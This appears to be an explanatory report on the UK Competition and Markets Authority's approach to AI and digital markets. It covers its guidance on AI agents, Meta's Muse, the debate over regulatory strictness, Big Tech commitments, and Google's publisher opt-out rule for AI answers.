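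The CMA's *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026), published on 9 March, is advice for businesses that use agents to answer queries, process refunds or recommend products. A business is as responsible for what its agent does as for what an employee does, even if another company built the agent. It should tell customers that they are dealing with AI if that might affect their decisions. It should also test the agent before using it, have a person check its work regularly and fix problems quickly. For example, if a refund agent keeps overlooking a shop's extended returns period, the shop has to correct the agent's instructions. A firm that breaks consumer law can be fined up to 10% of its worldwide turnover. The guidance is not legally binding, as RPC's *CMA guidance on complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026) notes, but businesses must still follow the law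 it explains.

Meta's Muse, which launched in the UK on 24 November 2026, is a different sort of product, a personal agent that acts for the consumer. The consumer therefore has to decide how much access and freedom to give it. In a statement that day, the CMA (2026) said that Meta must explain the risks both at sign-up and during use, and give people easy control over the agent. Meta's terms should hold no surprises about who is responsible when something goes wrong. Responsibility is harder to settle here than with a shop's refund agent, because the person harmed by a bad purchase may also have authorised the agent to make it.

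Meta had told the CMA of its plans several weeks earlier, and it changed its terms after the two talked. The CMA called the new terms fairer but did not say what had changed. It is still in discussions with Meta, and said it would review how Muse works in practice and act if it had concerns. It also advised customers to check their settings regularly and perhaps start slowly. The CMA and the other DRCF regulators set up a form for reporting problems.

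## Does the CMA slow AI innovation or do too little?

Think tanks that favour light regulation want the CMA to hold back and let AI break up old monopolies by itself. Many competitors and customers of the largest technology companies want it to move faster, before those monopolies spread into AI.

### The case for holding back

The Center for Data Innovation's *Comments to the CMA on Its Proposed Google SMS Designation*, from 2025, argues that AI is already bringing competition to search. Assistants such as ChatGPT and Perplexity let people skip the search engine. They can also combine answers from several specialised databases, so Google's index of the web could lose much of its value. Amazon's heavy spending on Google adverts looks like dependence, but it might be a late investment in a declining channel. The Center thinks the CMA's five-year forecast fails to account for these changes,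 and that intervening now could fix the market in its current form just as it opens up.

The International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE) also expects AI assistants to threaten Google. More generally, it argues that intervening wrongly usually does more harm than wrongly failing to intervene, especially in innovative markets, because the mistake is less likely to correct itself. High profits attract competitors, but no similar pressure removes a bad rule. ICLE's example is a 1987 order on package holidays. Firms bore the cost of complying with it for nearly 40 years, long after customers had moved from high-street travel agents to the internet.

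ICLE applies this reasoning to the power to test algorithms. Hayter told MPs in 2023 that the CMA lacked this power in its ordinary competition and consumer work, and in January 2026 the government proposed extending it to general competition cases. ICLE objects that firms would have to expose trade secrets, including the trained parameters of their AI models, and that no comparable jurisdiction has gone so far.

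In *CMA’s Google crackdown will put the UK’s AI revolution on hold*, a comment piece for City AM, Lesh warns that the UK could lose products and investment. Google had said that British users might lose early access to new features, and it had already delayed AI tools in the EU. Companies are now deciding where to build their next AI data centres, and Lesh fears that heavy-handed rules will lead them to build elsewhere. He also argues that the CMA's cloud inquiry relied on a view of the market from before ChatGPT, when customers worried more about switching costs than about AI.

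Lesh discloses positions at Freshwater Strategy and at the Institute of Economic Affairs, a free-market think tank. ICLE and the Center's parent body, the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, call themselves nonprofit and nonpartisan. Neither submission names any funders, so readers cannot tell from them whether companies with a stake in the outcome helped pay for the work.

### Rules for one firm at a time

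Hayter had answered much of this in January 2025, when Baroness Wheatcroft asked what the CMA had learned from the EU. The EU's Digital Markets Act lists duties and prohibitions in the law itself, and by then they applied equally to seven companies, across 24 combinations of company and service. The CMA instead has to investigate a firm in a particular activity and write rules to fit.

Hayter told the Communications and Digital Committee that rules made that way, and discussed with the firm in advance, gave him "good confidence" that the UK would not see AI products held back as the EU had. He would not say that the UK's law was better than the EU's, since the two were at different stages.

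Tailoring makes rules harder to predict, a drawback he did not mention. A company can read the EU's list in advance, but it cannot know what the CMA will require until the CMA has written the rule. The Center for Data Innovation makes this complaint about Gemini, which the CMA left out of its proposed search designation but kept under review. According to the Center, the Act in some cases lets the CMA make rules for products outside the designated activity. Talks can reduce the uncertainty, but only for companies that trust the CMA's informal assurances.

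In his September 2026 speech, Hayter conceded that the CMA's rules "can have significant costs" for the firms. He also said that being proportionate did not mean being timid.

The limited evidence so far favours Hayter. On the day the CMA designated Google, Bethell (2025), in *The CMA's designation of Google Search*, wrote for the company that UK users often got its innovations months before other Europeans, and gave this as a reason for restraint. After the CMA imposed its rule on publishers the following June, Google chose to pilot the new controls in Britain and then extend them worldwide, as LabourList's *On big tech good regulation helps good growth* (2026) points out. But Google had to build those controls anyway, so a rule that restricted a product it was about to launch would be a harder test.

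Cardell (2026), in *Reimagining competition*, said growing firms had told the CMA that its enforcement was not a significant factor in whether they stayed in the UK. However, these firms may have softened their answers because they were talking to their regulator, and they were not the very large companies whose investment in data centres Lesh is worried about.

### The case that the CMA is too soft

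The Coalition for App Fairness' *An Open Letter to the UK Government* (2026), dated 26 May, has 19 signatories. They complain that more than a year after the Act took effect, the CMA had not introduced remedies it had already identified for browsers, search engines and app stores. Companies are now building AI tools into these products. The signatories argue that the old problems will carry over into the AI era unless the CMA fixes them first.

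Their best example is iPhone browsers. Apple requires every browser on the iPhone to use Apple's engine, WebKit, which turns code into web pages. Open Web Advocacy, a campaign group that published the same letter, traces the CMA's work on this to June 2021. In March 2025 a CMA inquiry concluded that the restriction harmed competition. It left the remedy to the new regime and rated the chance of timely action as high. In May 2026 the CMA was still planning to look at browser engines later that year.

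Most of the signatories would gain from tougher enforcement. DuckDuckGo and Ecosia compete with Google in search, Mozilla and Vivaldi make browsers, Epic Games sells through app stores, and the newspaper groups want better terms for their articles. The consumer group Which? and the Institute for Public Policy Research (IPPR) also signed.

IPPR's *Bottleneck Britain* calls the law flexible, robust and proportionate, and blames senior politicians for failing to support it. IPPR wants the government to tell the CMA that lowering barriers for competitors matters more than attracting investment from the incumbents. It also commissioned a poll of 417 businesses, described in its *Big tech market power holds us back* (2026). More than a third said they had decided not to offer a product in the past two years because a major technology company dominated the market. About 68% said that leaving their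 main technology provider would be costly, disruptive or impossible.

The first figure is a rare attempt to count the forgone innovation that Hayter finds hard to measure. But it only counts what managers said, and some of the shelved products may have been poor ideas. IPPR also limited the poll to firms that rely heavily on large platforms, so the results do not represent British business as a whole. The second figure is evidence against Lesh's view, because it suggests that switching costs still mattered to such firms well into the AI boom.

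Marcus Bokkerink, who chaired the CMA until January 2025, goes further than IPPR. He told a conference that government policy was hastening the monopolisation of digital markets (Menon, 2026, *UK policy speeds up digital monopolization, former CMA chair Bokkerink says*). Open Web Advocacy quotes him as saying that enforcement against dominant American technology platforms "has effectively ceased". That was an exaggeration even in May 2026, since the CMA had designated Google and Apple the previous October. But it had not yet imposed any conduct requirements, and it has since imposed three.

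Bokkerink has inside knowledge of the regulator, and he lost his job in this dispute. IPPR thanked him in its report for his reflections (Lawson, 2026, *CMA*), so his testimony and the think tank's conclusions are not entirely independent.

### The big stick and the strategic steer

Wheatcroft put a version of this complaint to Hayter in January 2025. She expected large technology companies to use "every trick in the book", and doubted that "asking nicely, persuading and negotiating" would work on them. Hayter replied that the CMA needed both to speak softly and to carry a big stick, which he said was potentially substantial fines. She asked whether he had a date in mind for losing patience, and he would not give one.

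He also warned of regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the firms it is supposed to control. He thought earlier witnesses had missed this danger. The participative approach carries this risk because CMA staff spend so much time with those firms. Hayter's safeguard was to hear from everyone else too, including competitors, customers and consumer groups. The CMA would publish plain-English summaries to help small companies take part.

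Two weeks later, the pressure came from ministers. On 21 January 2025 Jonathan Reynolds, the Business Secretary, removed Bokkerink as chair and appointed Doug Gurr, a former head of Amazon UK. City AM's *New CMA chair to take pro-growth approach after Reeves intervention* called this the clearest signal yet of the government's attitude to regulators. Consulting more widely does not protect the CMA from this kind of pressure, because a committee of its board decides SMS cases and ministers can replace the board's chair.

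In its strategic steer that May, the government put economic growth first and asked the CMA to use its digital powers "independently, flexibly, proportionately and collaboratively". It also asked the CMA to consider what regulators abroad are doing and to avoid duplicating action that already solves a British problem. ICLE reads this as a reason to leave some cases to others, while Open Web Advocacy cites it as a reason to bring the benefits of the EU's law to Britain.

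Hayter defended the steer in September 2026, saying it was hard to argue that a competition authority should behave otherwise. He said IPPR's request for a new steer was a question for the government. Reynolds had returned to the business brief in July under the new prime minister, Andy Burnham (Jones, 2026, *Reynolds returns to a beefed-up business brief as Burnham axes DSIT*), and had already decided to keep the existing steer (Menon, 2026, *Burnham sticks with Starmer-era approach to UK competition policy*).

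Both sides understate how hard it is to establish whether the growth agenda has weakened enforcement. ICLE, which welcomes the emphasis on growth, found that the CMA opened no in-depth merger investigations in the year before January 2026. Cardell points out that 2025 was the CMA's second-highest year for competition fines, but such cases often take years, so those fines may reflect decisions made before the steer. There is no earlier record to compare in digital markets, because the CMA's new powers began the month Bokkerink left.

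### What Apple, Google, Amazon and Microsoft agreed to

Hayter defends the CMA on the grounds that it is doing what it said it would do. Besides the rule on publishers, it has required Google to rank search results fairly and to share data with other services (Saran, 2026, *CMA puts in place fair ranking measures on Google Search*). The commitments from Apple and Google, in force since 1 April 2026, cover how the two companies review and rank apps and how they use developers' data. Apple also runs a process for developers to request access to features of its devices.

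Hayter said that Amazon and Microsoft had already made concrete changes so that cloud customers could more easily combine services from different suppliers. The CMA could still open a formal SMS investigation if progress stalled. He noted that the former chair of its cloud inquiry had called this approach "perfectly sensible and pragmatic".

Peter Fortune, an MP quoted by Open Web Advocacy, objects that the app store commitments are not binding. He says that if Apple broke one, it would face no legal consequences and the CMA would have to start enforcement again. The CMA has already designated both companies, so it could move to a conduct requirement without designating them again, but it would still have lost the time it spent waiting.

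Hayter accepted part of the criticism. He said commitments are "only as good as the monitoring and enforcement of them" and invited the audience to judge the CMA on that. He said commitments had suited an early set of fairly well-understood problems, but he expected later problems to be trickier, and the CMA would not necessarily take the same view on commitments everywhere.

### Google's AI answers and the publishers

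The rule that the CMA imposed on Google on 3 June 2026 bears on both criticisms, because it is binding and deals directly with AI. Hayter's interview with Ponsford and the British Copyright Council's *Tender steps in the right direction* (2026) describe what publishers gain:

- They can keep a whole site or a single page out of AI Overviews, the summaries above Google's results, and AI Mode, its conversational search, without losing their place in ordinary search.
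- They can stop Google from using their material to train or fine-tune its models.
- When their material does appear in an AI answer, Google must credit it clearly and provide a link.
- Google must give them data on how often people see and click on that material, and on the quality of those clicks.

Publishers wanted finer control, and the Professional Publishers Association complained of a binary choice because a publisher cannot leave AI Overviews and stay in AI Mode. Hayter said the CMA had heard this request but had to consider whether the extra control was necessary. He thought control over individual pages was enough to strengthen publishers' negotiating position with Google.

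They also wanted Google to exclude their material unless they agreed to its use. Hayter called this "a bit of a red herring". Defaults matter for consumers, who rarely change them, but he found it hard to believe that businesses looking after their own interests could not use an opt-out. Google could in principle choose either design.

That answers the worry about inertia, but publishers have a bigger problem. Wolters Kluwer's *AI Overviews Are Harming Competition, Letting Publishers Opt-out Won’t Help* argues that a publisher that opts out will lose traffic to those that stay. If one newspaper withdraws, Google can write the same summary from a rival's report and link to that instead. Making publishers opt in would not fully solve this, since each would still be tempted to join while its rivals stayed out. Publishers would have more leverage if they withdrew together.

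Google had objected for different reasons. It said any new controls must avoid "breaking search" and confusing users, LexisNexis reported. CCIA, a technology trade association, warned that the government might later choose a different opt-out for copyright, leaving Google to run two systems.

Stan (2026) reports in *UK forces Google to offer AI search opt-out for publishers* that Google has since begun testing the controls and plans to offer them globally. But Tobitt (2026) writes in *‘Travesty’ if publishers don’t take up chance to opt out* that Google has reportedly threatened to exclude publishers from its pilot AI deals if they leave AI Overviews. If so, publishers would have to give up possible income to use a right that the CMA created to strengthen their bargaining position. At the event Tobitt covered, Eugene Huang of Prorata urged publishers to try opting out anyway. He has an interest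 in their opting out, because his company sells a system for sharing AI revenue with publishers.

The rule was slow to arrive. Publishers had complained about their dealings with Google since the CMA's advertising study of 2019–20, and a Lords committee had asked the CMA to treat firms' use of market dominance to obtain AI training data as an immediate priority. In January 2025 Hayter told the committee's members that the CMA had not formally gathered recent evidence on such issues. The rule came 17 months later, and Google had six months, until early December 2026, to build most of the controls. The Movement for an Open Web, a campaign group, thinks it could take until the end of 2027 to learn whether they work, though Hayter expected results much sooner.

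### What the disagreement turns on

Much depends on how fast AI erodes market power. In June 2025, more than two years after ChatGPT appeared, Google still handled over 90% of general searches in the UK, according to the CMA. That figure may miss some erosion, because questions put to ChatGPT instead of a search engine probably don't count as searches. Lesh cites Nokia, Myspace and Microsoft's Internet Explorer as dominant products or companies that declined quickly. These examples don't show how often such declines happen, and regulators were investigating Microsoft's browser in the same period, so competition may not fully explain its decline. Google also makes one of the leading AI models and puts AI answers at the top of its search results, so AI could protect its position as easily as destroy it.

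Whether intervening too much or too little would do more harm depends largely on how long Google's hold on search will last. Waiting does little harm if that hold will collapse within a few years anyway, but if it lasts, each year of delay gives Google more time to extend it into AI. ICLE is right that bad rules can outlive their purpose, but the package-holiday order it cites had no expiry date. SMS designations normally last five years, the same length as the review cycle ICLE recommends for fast-moving markets. Nobody has put comparable figures on the harm from each kind of mistake in this market.

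Cardell defends negotiated commitments as a way to get results without a lengthy formal process. Apple's and Google's took effect a little over five months after the CMA designated the companies in mobile platforms. The publisher rule came almost eight months after Google's designation in search, and Google then had up to six more months to comply. Negotiation was faster, but it also dealt with simpler problems, so this is only limited evidence that it works.

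Speed is useful only if the companies then change their behaviour. Hayter said that developers had started using Apple's new process, and that Apple would publish its first annual report on it by the end of September 2026. The number of requests Apple granted and how long developers waited would help show whether the process is working.
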